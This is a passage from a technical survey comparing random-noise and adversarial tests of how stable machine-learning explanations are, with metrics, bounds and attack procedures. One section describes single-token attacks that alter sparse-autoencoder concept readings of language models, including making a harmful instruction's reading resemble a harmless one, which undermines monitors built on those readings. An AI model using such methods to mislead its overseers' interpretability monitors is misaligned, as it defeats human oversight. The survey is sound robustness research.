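|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.86 | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Simple gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.28 | 1.15 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| SHAP | – | 0.35 | 0.93 | – |

Because the explanations have length 1, the distance between two of them corresponds to an angle. On MNIST, the simple gradient's distance of 0.86 is an angle of about 51 degrees, and SmoothGrad's 0.23 is about 13 degrees. Perpendicular explanations would be 1.41 apart, and the maximum distance is 2. SmoothGrad averaged the explanations of 200 copies of the input perturbed within a radius of 0.2, twice the radius used in the test. Yeh and colleagues write that SmoothGrad improved the sensitivity of every explainer on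 every data set, but in their table the simple gradient on CIFAR-10 stays at 1.15, an angle of about 70 degrees.

These figures are hard to compare even with others from the same paper. An appendix table gives 2.32 for the simple gradient times input on MNIST, while the main table gives 0.56. Two explanations of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the appendix table must have used a different scaling.

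### Stability relative to the model's own change

A model can give a noisy copy of an input the same label as the original but compute that label differently. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small network trained to separate two rings of points. Some noisy copies kept the class of the original, but their hidden-layer activations were closer to those of the other class. An accurate explanation of the model should change for such a copy, but a test based only on the size of the noise would count that change as a fault.

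Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose three ratios, which all have the relative change in the explanation on top. Relative input stability divides it by the relative change in the input:

$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x - x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}.$$

The divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, the maximum is over nearby copies $x'$ with the same predicted class, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. In the denominator, relative representation stability uses the relative change in a hidden layer's activations, and relative output stability uses the absolute change in the logits, the raw class scores before the model converts them to probabilities. For all three measures, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

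For example, suppose a noisy copy changes the input by 5 per cent, the hidden layer by 60 per cent, the logits by 0.1 and the explanation by 30 per cent. Dividing the explanation's change (0.3) by each of the others gives ratios of 6 for the input, 0.5 for the hidden layer and 3 for the logits. The explanation changed more than the input but less than the hidden layer, so much of its change may simply reflect the model.

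Features that hardly matter can dominate all three measures, because the numerator uses the relative change in each score. A score that rises from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as a change of 1,000 per cent, while a leading score that falls from 0.5 to 0.25 counts as only 50 per cent. Another weakness is that output stability depends on the choice of $\epsilon_{\min}$ when the logits for a noisy copy are almost unchanged.

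Agarwal and colleagues tested six explainers and a control that assigns importance at random. They took 100 test points from each of three data sets, which covered German credit applicants, defendants released on bail and adult incomes, and made 50 perturbed copies of each point. They added Gaussian noise of scale 0.05 to numerical features and rarely changed binary ones, aiming to keep the copies close to realistic data. No explainer was completely stable, but SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output measures, by 12.7 per cent on average. Its own averaging used noise of the same scale as the test.

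### Two reliability scores from 2026

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proposes the Explanation Reliability Index, or ERI, which turns the average movement of an explanation into a score between 0 and 1. If $\Delta(x)$ is the mean distance between the original explanation and those of the altered inputs, then

$$\text{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}.$$

The input-noise version of the index adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature and places no condition on the prediction. Other versions measure the effect of merging two nearly identical features, retraining the model, moving along a time series or shifting the data distribution. The paper states that the index describes typical variation and not the worst case, which matches its formula. The score still has to be reported with $\sigma$, since nearly any explainer can score close to 1 if the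 noise is small enough.

The experiments use 500 random samples and ten seeds, on brain recordings, smartphone motion data, Norwegian electricity demand and CIFAR-10. For integrated gradients on a CIFAR-10 network, the score is 0.9921 under Gaussian noise and 0.8117 for redundant features, which correspond to mean changes in the explanation of about 0.008 and 0.23. The explanations therefore barely change under noise but change noticeably in the redundant-features test, which also involves no attacker.

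The paper's figures for the other three data sets are less reliable. Its table lists movements instead of scores, and one entry is negative, which is impossible for an average of distances. The movements for integrated gradients under noise are about 0.997, which would mean a score of only 0.50, yet the appendix describes the method as a typical high scorer on this test.

*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* designs its score, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES), for business data. It gives each feature a weight $w_j$ proportional to 1 divided by its rank in the original explanation, so with 20 features the top five hold 63.5 per cent of the weight. The score compares the average weighted change over $K$ noisy copies with the weighted size of the original explanation:

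$$\text{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right).$$

Because the ranks come only from the original explanation, the measure gives too little weight to a feature that becomes important after the perturbation, a change that matters to readers of explanations. If the least important of 20 features rises to the top, its change counts one twentieth as much as the same change in the feature originally ranked first.

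The experiments add 3 per cent noise to the numerical features of 100 test cases at a time, with 20 copies per case. They use exact Shapley values, so the explainer adds no sampling variation. The models are a random forest, which averages many independent decision trees, and three kinds of boosted trees, which build each tree to correct the earlier ones. The last column is for models trained with SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples of the rarer class.

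| Model | Customer churn | German credit | Staff attrition | Staff attrition with SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.954 | 0.973 | 0.936 | 0.772 |
| CatBoost | 0.903 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.867 |
| LightGBM | 0.879 | 0.930 | 0.936 | 0.700 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.894 | 0.808 | 0.761 |

The random forest has the highest stability score on the churn and credit data, and CatBoost has the highest on the attrition data. SMOTE raised the random forest's F1 score, a measure of how well it identifies the rarer class, from 0.172 to 0.333, but lowered the stability of its explanations from 0.936 to 0.772. With LightGBM after SMOTE, the mean stability score was 0.700, but individual employees' scores ranged from 0 to 0.89, so the noise completely changed the explanations for some employees.

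CIES partly measures the model's own stability. The procedure keeps every noisy copy, even if its predicted class changes. The score's rank correlation with the stability of the predicted probability is 0.72 for the random forest and 0.33 to 0.44 for the boosted models. The paper accepts this, arguing that a manager who receives inconsistent explanations will distrust them whatever the cause.

For comparison, the paper computes the Lipschitz ratio and converts it to a score of 1/(1 + ratio). Averaged over all data sets and training conditions, CatBoost scores 0.494 with the mean ratio and 0.307 with the largest, but 0.924 on CIES. The choice of distance therefore made a bigger difference than the choice between mean and maximum. Unlike the Lipschitz ratio, CIES gives little weight to minor features and divides by the size of the explanation. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* describes the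 largest ratio as worst-case sensitivity, although it is only the largest among the sampled copies.

### How close random draws come to the worst direction

The same problem affects the 50-draw maxima of Yeh and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues. Its size is easiest to calculate when a single direction $v$ is responsible for nearly all of the explanation's movement. Let $u$ be a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions. Its component along $v$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}\,e^{t\,u\cdot v} \le e^{t^2/2d}$ for every $t$. If $M$ is the largest component among $n$ independent draws, then for any $t > 0$

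$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}M} \le \mathbb{E}\,e^{tM} \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,e^{t\,u_i\cdot v} \le n\,e^{t^2/2d}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}M \le \ln n/t + t/2d$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2d\ln n}$, where the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}M \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}.$$

The table gives the bound as a percentage of 1, the component of a draw that points exactly along the worst direction.

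| Number of features | 10 draws | 50 draws | 500 draws | 500,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 28 | 35 | 51 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 7.7 | 10 | 13 | 18 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

On a CIFAR-10 image, the best of 50 random draws moves the explanation about 5 per cent as far as the worst direction does, and the best of 500,000 about 9 per cent. Taking 10,000 times as many draws does not double the result, because the result grows only with the square root of $\ln n$. To reach 50 per cent, a tester would need at least $e^{384}$ draws, a number with 167 digits. A step against $v$ moves the explanation as far as a step along it, but counting both raises the 5 and 9 per cent figures only to 5.5 and 9.5 per cent.

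This shortfall can reverse a comparison between explainers. With 10,000 features, the earlier explainer A, which responds to a single direction, has a true max-sensitivity of $10\epsilon$, while B, which responds equally to all directions, has a true max-sensitivity of $\epsilon$. With 50 random draws of length $\epsilon$, a tester would typically find at most about $0.3\epsilon$ for A and exactly $\epsilon$ for B, and would conclude that A is more than three times as stable. The reported maxima would rank the explainers in the same order as their average movement, which is the reverse of their true order.

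Random draws come much closer to the maximum when many directions are harmful. If a quarter of all directions shared the largest stretch and the rest had none, a single draw would typically reach half of the maximum. Random draws also do better on data with few features. The German credit data have seven numerical features, and in seven dimensions the best of 20 random directions typically has a component of about 0.74 along any given direction. A sampled maximum can therefore be a reasonable estimate on such data, but on photographs it is only a lower bound and may be far too low. The size of the shortfall on a real network depends on the network, and only a directed search on the same explainer can show it.

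Random draws can bound the probability of a large change in the explanation. If none of 50 independent draws moves the explanation by more than a threshold chosen in advance, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than 6 per cent of perturbations from that noise distribution would. With 500 draws, the figure is 0.6 per cent. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features, so it is as valid for photographs as for small tables. But it applies only to the noise distribution sampled, and it doesn't limit how far the explanation can move in the rare cases that exceed the threshold.

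### Whether the noise resembles a real disturbance

Random-noise tests directly measure how much the random error in a user's inputs typically changes an explanation, if the test noise has the same distribution as that error. The main objection is that the distributions often differ. Independent noise on every pixel resembles the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, but few other changes that affect photographs. A change in lighting, a slight blur or a small camera movement alters neighbouring pixels together.

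This difference has a large effect in high dimensions. Suppose the lighting changes and every number in a CIFAR-10 image rises by 0.05. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 has about the same length as this change, but it typically shifts the average brightness by only about 0.0009 because its ups and downs nearly cancel. An explainer that is highly sensitive to brightness and to nothing else would therefore pass the noise test but fail when the lighting changes. An explainer may also fail the noise test because it responds to pixel noise that no camera in use produces.

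Tabular data raise similar difficulties. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* motivates its noise with everyday errors, such as a reported income off by a few per cent or a count of credit inquiries that lags by one entry. Noise of 3 per cent fits the income but not the count. It turns 2 inquiries into about 1.94 or 2.06, while the real error turns them into 1 or 3. A decision tree that splits at 2.5 treats 3 differently from 2, but the noise would have to exceed eight standard deviations to move 2 across that split.

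The paper's algorithm also adds the noise after scaling, so the 3 per cent applies to the scaled value, not the original. If the scaling subtracts the mean, an income close to the average hardly changes. A scaled value of exactly zero is an exception, since it receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, a thousand times that for a value of 0.001.

Categorical features can't be changed by a small amount. CIES leaves them alone, so it never perturbs 13 of the 20 features in the German credit data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider continuous perturbations not very meaningful for such data. COMPAS, a set of criminal records, consists of categorical features, so they instead compared each person with similar people among roughly 600 test cases, much as Bhatt and colleagues do.

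The tester can still use random draws, because the noise can come from any distribution the tester is able to sample, including recorded sensor errors, shifts in lighting or counts that are off by one. The size of the noise also has to match the errors of interest. An image stored in 256 brightness levels has a rounding error of at most half a level, or about 0.2 per cent of the full range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius of 0.1 that Yeh and colleagues used is about 50 times as large. A user therefore can't tell from their figure of 0.86 for the simple gradient on MNIST whether rounding changes the map, and would have to repeat the test with noise the size of the rounding error.

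## How adversarial perturbations of explanations are found

The worst case $A(x)$ is the largest change in the explanation that a perturbation within the budget $\epsilon$ can cause without changing the label. No formula gives its exact value for a deep network, so researchers search for it by improving a perturbation step by step. The choice of method depends on whether the explainer has usable gradients and whether the input can change by small amounts.

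### Following the gradient

Ghorbani and colleagues built an iterative attack for images. The attack can't use top-k intersection to choose its steps, because that measure stays constant as the image changes slightly, then jumps. It instead maximises one of three smoother objectives, computed from scores $\phi_i$ that are non-negative and sum to 1 over the image.

| Attack | Quantity to increase | Intended effect |
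|---|---|---|
| Top-k | $-\sum_{i \in B} \phi_i(x')$, where $B$ holds the $k$ highest-scored features of the original image | The original top features lose importance |
| Mass-centre | $\lVert C(x') - C(x) \rVert_2$, where $C$ is the average pixel position, weighted by score | The bright area of the map moves across the image |
| Targeted | $\sum_{i \in T} \phi_i(x')$, where $T$ is a region that the attacker picks | Importance gathers in that region |

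These objectives are only proxies for the damage the attacker wants. In the invented loan model, the change reduces the original top four features' share of the total score from 0.72 to 0.56, and two of them drop out of the top four. But their share could have fallen by the same amount with all four still on top, if features 1 and 2 alone had lost importance and the other six had each gained an equal part of that loss.

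Each attack then runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel, and move each pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign: $x^{(p)} = x^{(p-1)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla D)$.
3. Clip the result, so that any pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its original value returns to that limit.
4. After $P$ steps, discard every image whose predicted class has changed, and return the one with the highest objective among the rest.

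The steps use only the signs of the gradient because an $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each pixel's change separately, and to first order the best perturbation changes every pixel by the full limit. Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 steps of size 0.5. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, a pixel reaches its limit after 16 steps in one direction, which leaves many steps for reversing earlier changes.

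Steps 2 and 3 don't prevent the predicted class from changing, so the attack needs the final selection. The selection also helps because fixed-length steps can overshoot and leave the last image worse than an earlier one. The version in *FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020), a paper on training networks to have stable attributions, instead ends the loop as soon as the predicted class changes.

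A search that maximizes distance from the original explanation has no gradient to follow at the original image. The distance is at its minimum of zero there, so a smooth distance has zero gradient, and the mass-centre distance has a sharp point where its derivative is undefined. Shifting the image slightly at random before the first step solves this problem. The top-k and targeted objectives usually have a nonzero gradient from the start.

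On 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, the top-k and mass-centre attacks lowered rank correlation and top-1000 intersection by similar amounts, and by far more than random sign perturbations did. The mass-centre attack changed the maps' appearance most. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three explainers to attack. In one targeted attack on a photograph labelled "trailer truck", the region highlighted by the map moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

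Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by scoring each training image by how much giving it more weight would change the model's loss on the test image. They took a single signed step of full size, chosen to lower the influence of the three most influential training images. With a budget of 8, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

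### A smooth stand-in for ReLU

When the explanation is itself a gradient, the search steps depend on the model's second derivatives. These are zero inside each linear region of a ReLU network, so the search would never leave the original image. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore compute the steps with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$, in place of each ReLU. They then test the finished image on the original ReLU network, where the attack still works, so its success is not an artifact of the replacement.

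Ivankay and colleagues' 2020 version keeps the ReLU network's own attributions throughout and borrows only the second derivative from softplus. For a unit with input $z$ this is

$$\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The value of $\beta$ matters a great deal. At $z = 0.5$ the expression is 0.0025 for $\beta = 0.01$, 0.235 for $\beta = 1$, 0.066 for $\beta = 10$ and about $2 \times 10^{-20}$ for $\beta = 100$. A very sharp softplus is the most faithful copy of ReLU, but it leaves almost every unit without a usable slope. When Ivankay and colleagues varied $\beta$ on a network trained on MNIST, the measured top-k intersection changed considerably, and at extreme values the attack could no longer find good perturbations. The network and the explainer were the same in every run.

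### Aiming for a chosen map

The 2019 attack of Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, which made saliency maps reproduce arbitrary targets, is more ambitious than moving importance into a region. The attacker fixes a complete map $t$, for example the map of an unrelated image, and wants the explanation to match it pixel by pixel. A natural way to pose this is to minimise

$$\lVert \phi(x+\delta) - t \rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x) \rVert_2^2,$$

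where $F$ is the vector of the model's outputs for all classes and $\gamma$ sets how heavily a change in them counts. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, while the second holds the outputs in place. This is a stricter condition than an unchanged label. A success is also harder to dismiss as noise, since an explanation that merely scatters would not form a recognisable picture.

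### Searches that need no gradients

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimate the local Lipschitz ratio by Bayesian optimisation because many explainers provide no gradient to follow and each explanation takes a lot of computation. The method fits a statistical model to the ratios computed so far and uses it to predict the ratio at untried points, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then computes the true ratio at a point where the prediction is high or very uncertain, refits the model and repeats.

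They allowed 200 computations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so even 200 points are fewer than the number of dimensions, and the true maximum could be much higher than the one found. The lower limit should also have made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are. But LIME was still among the least stable explainers, so the unequal limits don't explain that result.

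LIME's own randomness might inflate the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.05, then comparing that input with a point only 0.001 away gives a ratio of at least about 50, even if the input change had no effect. A search for the largest ratio will tend to select such points. Using the same random masks for every input removes the problem. The formula also doesn't require the predicted class to stay the same, so a high ratio alone doesn't show that it did.

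*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm that needs only the outputs of the model and the explainer. It starts with 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of an image. Each copy's fitness is the distance between its explanation and the original one, negated if the predicted class has changed, so that copies that break the label constraint rank below all the others. The distance is usually 1 divided by the Pearson correlation, so maximising it pushes the correlation towards zero. The algorithm picks parents with a probability proportional to fitness, swaps half of the pixels between the parents in each pair, and randomly alters some of the offspring's pixels within the budget. It repeats this up to 500 times.

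The genetic algorithm of Huang and colleagues computes about 500,000 explanations per image, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues use 300 gradient steps. But it works on LIME and SHAP as well as on gradient explainers, and it finds much larger changes than random sampling does with the same number of explanations. Huang and colleagues wrongly attribute random sampling to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who used Bayesian optimisation, so the comparison doesn't show how the genetic algorithm performs against that method.

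They also search for the reverse failure, an image whose predicted class changes while its explanation stays nearly the same. Such images are rare, so the algorithm first selects only for misclassification, and starts selecting for similar explanations once more than half of the population is misclassified. An attacker could use such an image to hide a wrong prediction, because the explanation map would look familiar.

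### Replacing words

In text, an attacker has to replace whole words, so the budget limits how many words may change, and additional rules keep the meaning similar. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-stage attack called TextExplanationFooler.

The first stage blanks out each word in turn, measures how far the attribution moves, and sorts the words by this effect. The second stage works down the list, skipping function words such as "the". For each word, it takes up to 15 candidates from a synonym dictionary based on word embeddings and discards those with a different part of speech. It tries each remaining candidate in the text, rejects any that changes the predicted class, and chooses the one that moves the attribution furthest from the original. The attack ends when it has replaced the permitted share of words. For a news item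 of 45 words and a limit of 20 per cent, this requires computing at most about 180 explanations if every word it tries yields a replacement.

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same greedy procedure and allows up to half the words to be replaced. Greedy search is fast because it never revisits a choice, but it can therefore miss pairs of replacements that change the explanation substantially only when made together.

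In one of Ivankay and colleagues' examples, replacing a few words of a news item about Romania yields a Pearson correlation of −0.07 between the attributions before and after the change, while the probability of the class "World" only falls from 0.99 to 0.97. However, one replacement turns "Rumsfeld" into "Clinton", which isn't a synonym, and an explanation may reasonably change when the text is about a different person. The new words can also warrant different scores from the words they replace, a problem that doesn't arise when every pixel of an image changes imperceptibly.

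An attacker may not need access to the model. Ivankay and colleagues collected the most frequent replacements from successful attacks on half of the test texts, such as "cinematographic" for "movie" and "decent" for "good". Applying this fixed list to the other half, without querying the model, also lowered the correlation between attributions.

The quality of the candidates makes a large difference. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, kept the two stages but took candidates from a language model that predicts masked words from their context. They also score each attack by a ratio, the change in the attribution divided by the change in the text's meaning, which a separate sentence-comparison model measures. This is a counterpart for text of the local Lipschitz estimate. For the sentence "press the delete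 key", the results are:

| Attack | Replacement for "press" | Pearson correlation | Similarity of the texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextExplanationFooler | newspaper | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| With masked-word candidates | hit | −0.05 | 0.98 | 30 |

Most of the rise in the ratio comes from the smaller change in meaning, but the attribution also moves about 2.6 times as far. Across five data sets and 16 combinations of model and explainer, the new attack raised the ratio, summed over different word limits, by about 30 to 50 per cent in most cases. Its replacements fit the context but need not have the same meaning. In another example, "ben vs. the streak" becomes "ben vs. the steelers", and the comparison model still rates the whole texts 0.97 similar.

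### Concept readings of language models

A similar search works on explanations that describe a language model's internal state. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained layer that converts the model's activations into a long list of numbers, called latents, of which only a few are non-zero for any given text. Researchers associate many of the latents with nameable concepts and use the active ones to describe what the model represents. Anyone who monitors a model using these descriptions would want them to be stable.

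Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B by changing a single token (a word or part of one). They measured the top-k intersection of the most active latents. Because this measure gives no gradient, they adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method developed to find prompts that make models produce harmful text. The search uses the gradient of a smooth loss, such as the cosine similarity between latents before the sparsity step, to shortlist 300 promising tokens. It then tries a batch of 100 or 200 changes, keeps the one that scores best on top-k intersection, and repeats for 10 to 30 rounds.

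Some of the attacks move the reading away from the original. Others move it towards that of an unrelated text, for example from a harmful instruction towards a harmless one. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, one token cut the overlap with the original reading to roughly 20 to 30 per cent, or nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text's reading. Searches for a token that would switch off particular latents succeeded for about 90 per cent of those latents. These figures are averages over every position where the token could go. An attacker would choose the most effective position, so the worst case for one token is at least as bad.

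Li and colleagues also had a language model replace one word with a synonym, without searching for a replacement that would do damage. This lowered the overlap to between 66 and 73 per cent, depending on the model, but never switched the selected latents on or off.

The attack doesn't require the language model's output to stay the same, so the autoencoder's readings might have changed because the model's internal state did. To check, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to detect one broad concept per data set, such as whether a prompt is harmful. After the attacks, the share of texts in which the classifiers missed the concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by much less, so the broad concept survived in the activations. But testing for one concept can't show that everything else in the activations stayed the same, and a single token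 can change a sentence's meaning substantially. The evidence is strong that a monitor can't rely on the exact set of active latents, but weaker that the autoencoder alone is the cause.

### What success and failure prove

Even a crude search proves that an explanation is fragile if it finds a perturbation within the budget that changes the explanation but not the label. Anyone can check this by running the model and the explainer on both inputs. The proof applies only to that explainer, network and input. In the 2020 experiments, Ivankay and colleagues trained seven MNIST networks that differed only in how their weights were initialised. All were about 99 per cent accurate, but the average top-k intersection between the simple gradient explanations before and after an attack ranged from 0.09 to 0.27.

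A failed search doesn't prove that an explanation is stable, because a better search may succeed. For example, the synonym attack on text made explainers and models seem less fragile than the masked-word attack later showed the same ones to be. Li and colleagues could not activate the latents that were least active for a text, and they suspect that many of these are "dead", meaning that no input activates them. A dead latent is perfectly stable but useless, and a failed search doesn't show whether a latent is dead or would have been activated by a longer search.

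Explainers whose output changes in jumps are especially likely to pass a gradient attack even though they aren't robust. Suppose an explainer computes smooth scores but reports only a 1 for the top feature and a 0 for every other feature. If the two leading scores are 0.51 and 0.49, a tiny change to the input leaves the report unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero, and the search ends at the original input, with a distance of zero between the explanations. But a perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.011 and raises the second by the same amount moves the 1 to the other feature. Tree-based models cause the same problem even when the explainer doesn't round its scores. A random forest's output is constant within small regions of the input space and jumps between them, so SHAP values with a fixed baseline do the same. Ivankay and colleagues' 2020 paper leaves attacks on non-differentiable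 explainers such as occlusion to future work.

An attacker can work around the jumps by searching on a smooth substitute, such as one that uses softplus, and then checking the result on the real explainer. The attacker can also use a search method that only compares outputs. In the example, a search on the underlying scores would easily find the reversal.

Two simple checks can reveal that an attack has missed the worst case. The first is to compare the attack with a few hundred random perturbations that stay within the budget and keep the label. If any of them changes the explanation more than the attack did, the attack has failed. The second is to increase the budget. The largest change found should not shrink, since the larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allowed. An attack that passes both checks may still have missed the worst case, and only a proof that covers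 every perturbation within the budget can rule that out.

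## Experiments that run both tests on the same explainers

When a study runs both tests on the same explainer, model and images, it shows how much more an adversarial search changes the explanation than random noise does. If the study covers several explainers, it also shows whether both tests rank them the same way. The rankings can match even when the adversarial search changes the explanations much more than noise does.

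### How much more damage a search finds

Ghorbani and colleagues ran their experiment on 512 ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. When they randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the simple gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Adversarial attacks limited to changes of the same size lowered the overlap much further.

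All three explainers do badly even on the random-noise test when judged by overlap alone, but the maps look less changed than the overlap scores suggest. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far the centre of the map's importance moved, and found that this distance matched visible change better than overlap or rank correlation did. Random-sign noise altered small patches of the map but left its overall shape mostly intact, while the mass-centre attack moved the bright area across the image.

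On CIFAR-10 the attacks again did more damage than noise, though less than on ImageNet. Ghorbani and colleagues take this as support for their theory that explanations become more fragile as the number of input features grows. The support is weak because the two experiments used different networks as well as different image sizes.

The contrast between random and adversarial perturbations is sharper for influence functions, which score training images instead of pixels. The test set was 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers. Random sign perturbations with a budget of about 10 lowered the average rank correlation between the old and new rankings to 0.8, while the one-step attack with a budget of 8 left them essentially uncorrelated. In one example the attack almost reversed the ranking, so the training images that had most supported the prediction now counted most against it.

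A drop in correlation isn't proportional to the change in the scores, so drops of 0.2 under random perturbation and about 1 under attack don't mean that the attack did five times the damage. Suppose a perturbation adds to the original scores an unrelated change whose spread is $r$ times theirs. The Pearson correlation between the old and new scores is then $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to $r = 0.75$ and a correlation of 0.1 to $r \approx 10$, and any larger change also gives a correlation near zero. Rank correlation flattens out in much the same way, so a value near zero puts no upper limit on how far the attack moved the scores.

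A distance has no such floor. Huang and colleagues compared their genetic search with plain random sampling, allowing each method 500,000 perturbed copies per image. They averaged the results over 100 images from each of three data sets, including CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Max-sensitivity, random sampling | 15.2 | 38.5 | 11.3 |
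| Max-sensitivity, genetic search | 36.1 | 328.1 | 192.2 |
| Search divided by sampling | 2.4 | 8.5 | 17 |
| Lipschitz estimate, random sampling | 2.8 | 40.2 | 3.6 |
| Lipschitz estimate, genetic search | 13.7 | 314.9 | 65.6 |
| Search divided by sampling | 5.0 | 7.8 | 18 |

Evaluators usually take 10 or 50 random draws. Even with half a million, the largest change in the explanation was only 6 per cent of the largest change found by the genetic search on CelebA, 12 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 42 per cent on MNIST. The random draws' share of the true maximum may be lower still, because the genetic search can also miss it. That search was designed to find the largest mean squared error between explanations, and Huang and colleagues computed max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate from the same population of images, so a search designed for either of those measures might have found larger values.

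The ratios in mean squared error are far higher, at 72 on CIFAR-10 and about 246 on CelebA. They are largely the same result in different units, because mean squared error grows with the square of the distance, and 8.5 squared is about 72.

For an explanation that responds to a single direction, the earlier bound for 500,000 draws was about 9 per cent of the maximum on CIFAR-10 and 18 per cent on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 result is close to its bound. Random sampling on MNIST far exceeded the bound, so either many directions damage those explanations or the search stopped well short of the worst one. The bound also assumes that the explanation changes in proportion to the perturbation, which is doubtful at a radius as large as 0.3.

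### When noise looks as damaging as an attack

Top-k intersection can make the gap between the tests look small even when it is large. If random noise removes 70 per cent of the original pixels from the top k, an attack that removes all of them looks only 1.4 times as bad. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) report in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that, under the usual measures, a random perturbation can be as strong as the established attacks.

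They blame the measures, because top-k intersection and rank correlation compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same position. If a highlighted edge shifts one pixel to the left, a viewer sees the same edge, but top-k intersection can count every pixel on it as lost.

Their remedy, which they call LENS, for "locality-sensitive", gives credit for near misses. Let $S$ be the set of the top $k$ pixels before the perturbation and $T$ the set after it. Let $N_w(S)$ contain every pixel that lies at most $w$ rows and $w$ columns from some pixel in $S$. The two scores are

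$$\text{LENS-prec} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{LENS-recall} = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}.$$

LENS-prec is the share of the old top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and LENS-recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an old top pixel nearby. When $w = 0$, both equal top-k intersection.

The table shows how three possible changes affect the scores, with $w = 1$, for a 10 by 10 pixel picture whose top three pixels are in row 2, at columns 2, 3 and 4.

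| Change to the map | New top three (row, column) | Top-3 intersection | LENS-prec | LENS-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three move down one row | (3,2), (3,3), (3,4) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three jump to the far corner | (9,8), (9,9), (9,10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One stays and two jump | (2,3), (9,8), (9,9) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

Top-3 intersection gives the small shift and the complete relocation the same score and ranks the last change as the mildest of the three. The last row also shows why both LENS scores are necessary. LENS-prec is perfect because one top pixel remains in the middle of the old group, even though two thirds of the new top pixels are in the wrong corner.

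Kamath and colleagues tested integrated gradients with random perturbations and with the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), the top-100 intersection was near 40 per cent, but LENS-prec with $w = 1$ was above 90 per cent. For a photograph of a flower after the top-k attack, the top-1000 intersection was 0.14. With $w = 1$ and $w = 2$ respectively, LENS-prec was 0.37 and 0.62, and LENS-recall was 0.25 and 0.40.

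Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet with SqueezeNet. Top-1000 intersection fell considerably even under random-sign perturbations. LENS-recall at $w = 3$ gave much higher scores for the same perturbations, and the scores rose again when the selected top pixels also had to be spread out over the image, so that one small bright patch could not supply all of them.

Some of the drop in top-k intersection, under attacks as well as noise, therefore comes from top-ranked pixels shifting only a short distance. LENS makes both kinds of perturbation look less damaging. It widens the gap between them only if noise causes more of the short shifts and attacks cause more of the long ones, as the ImageNet maps of Ghorbani and colleagues suggest.

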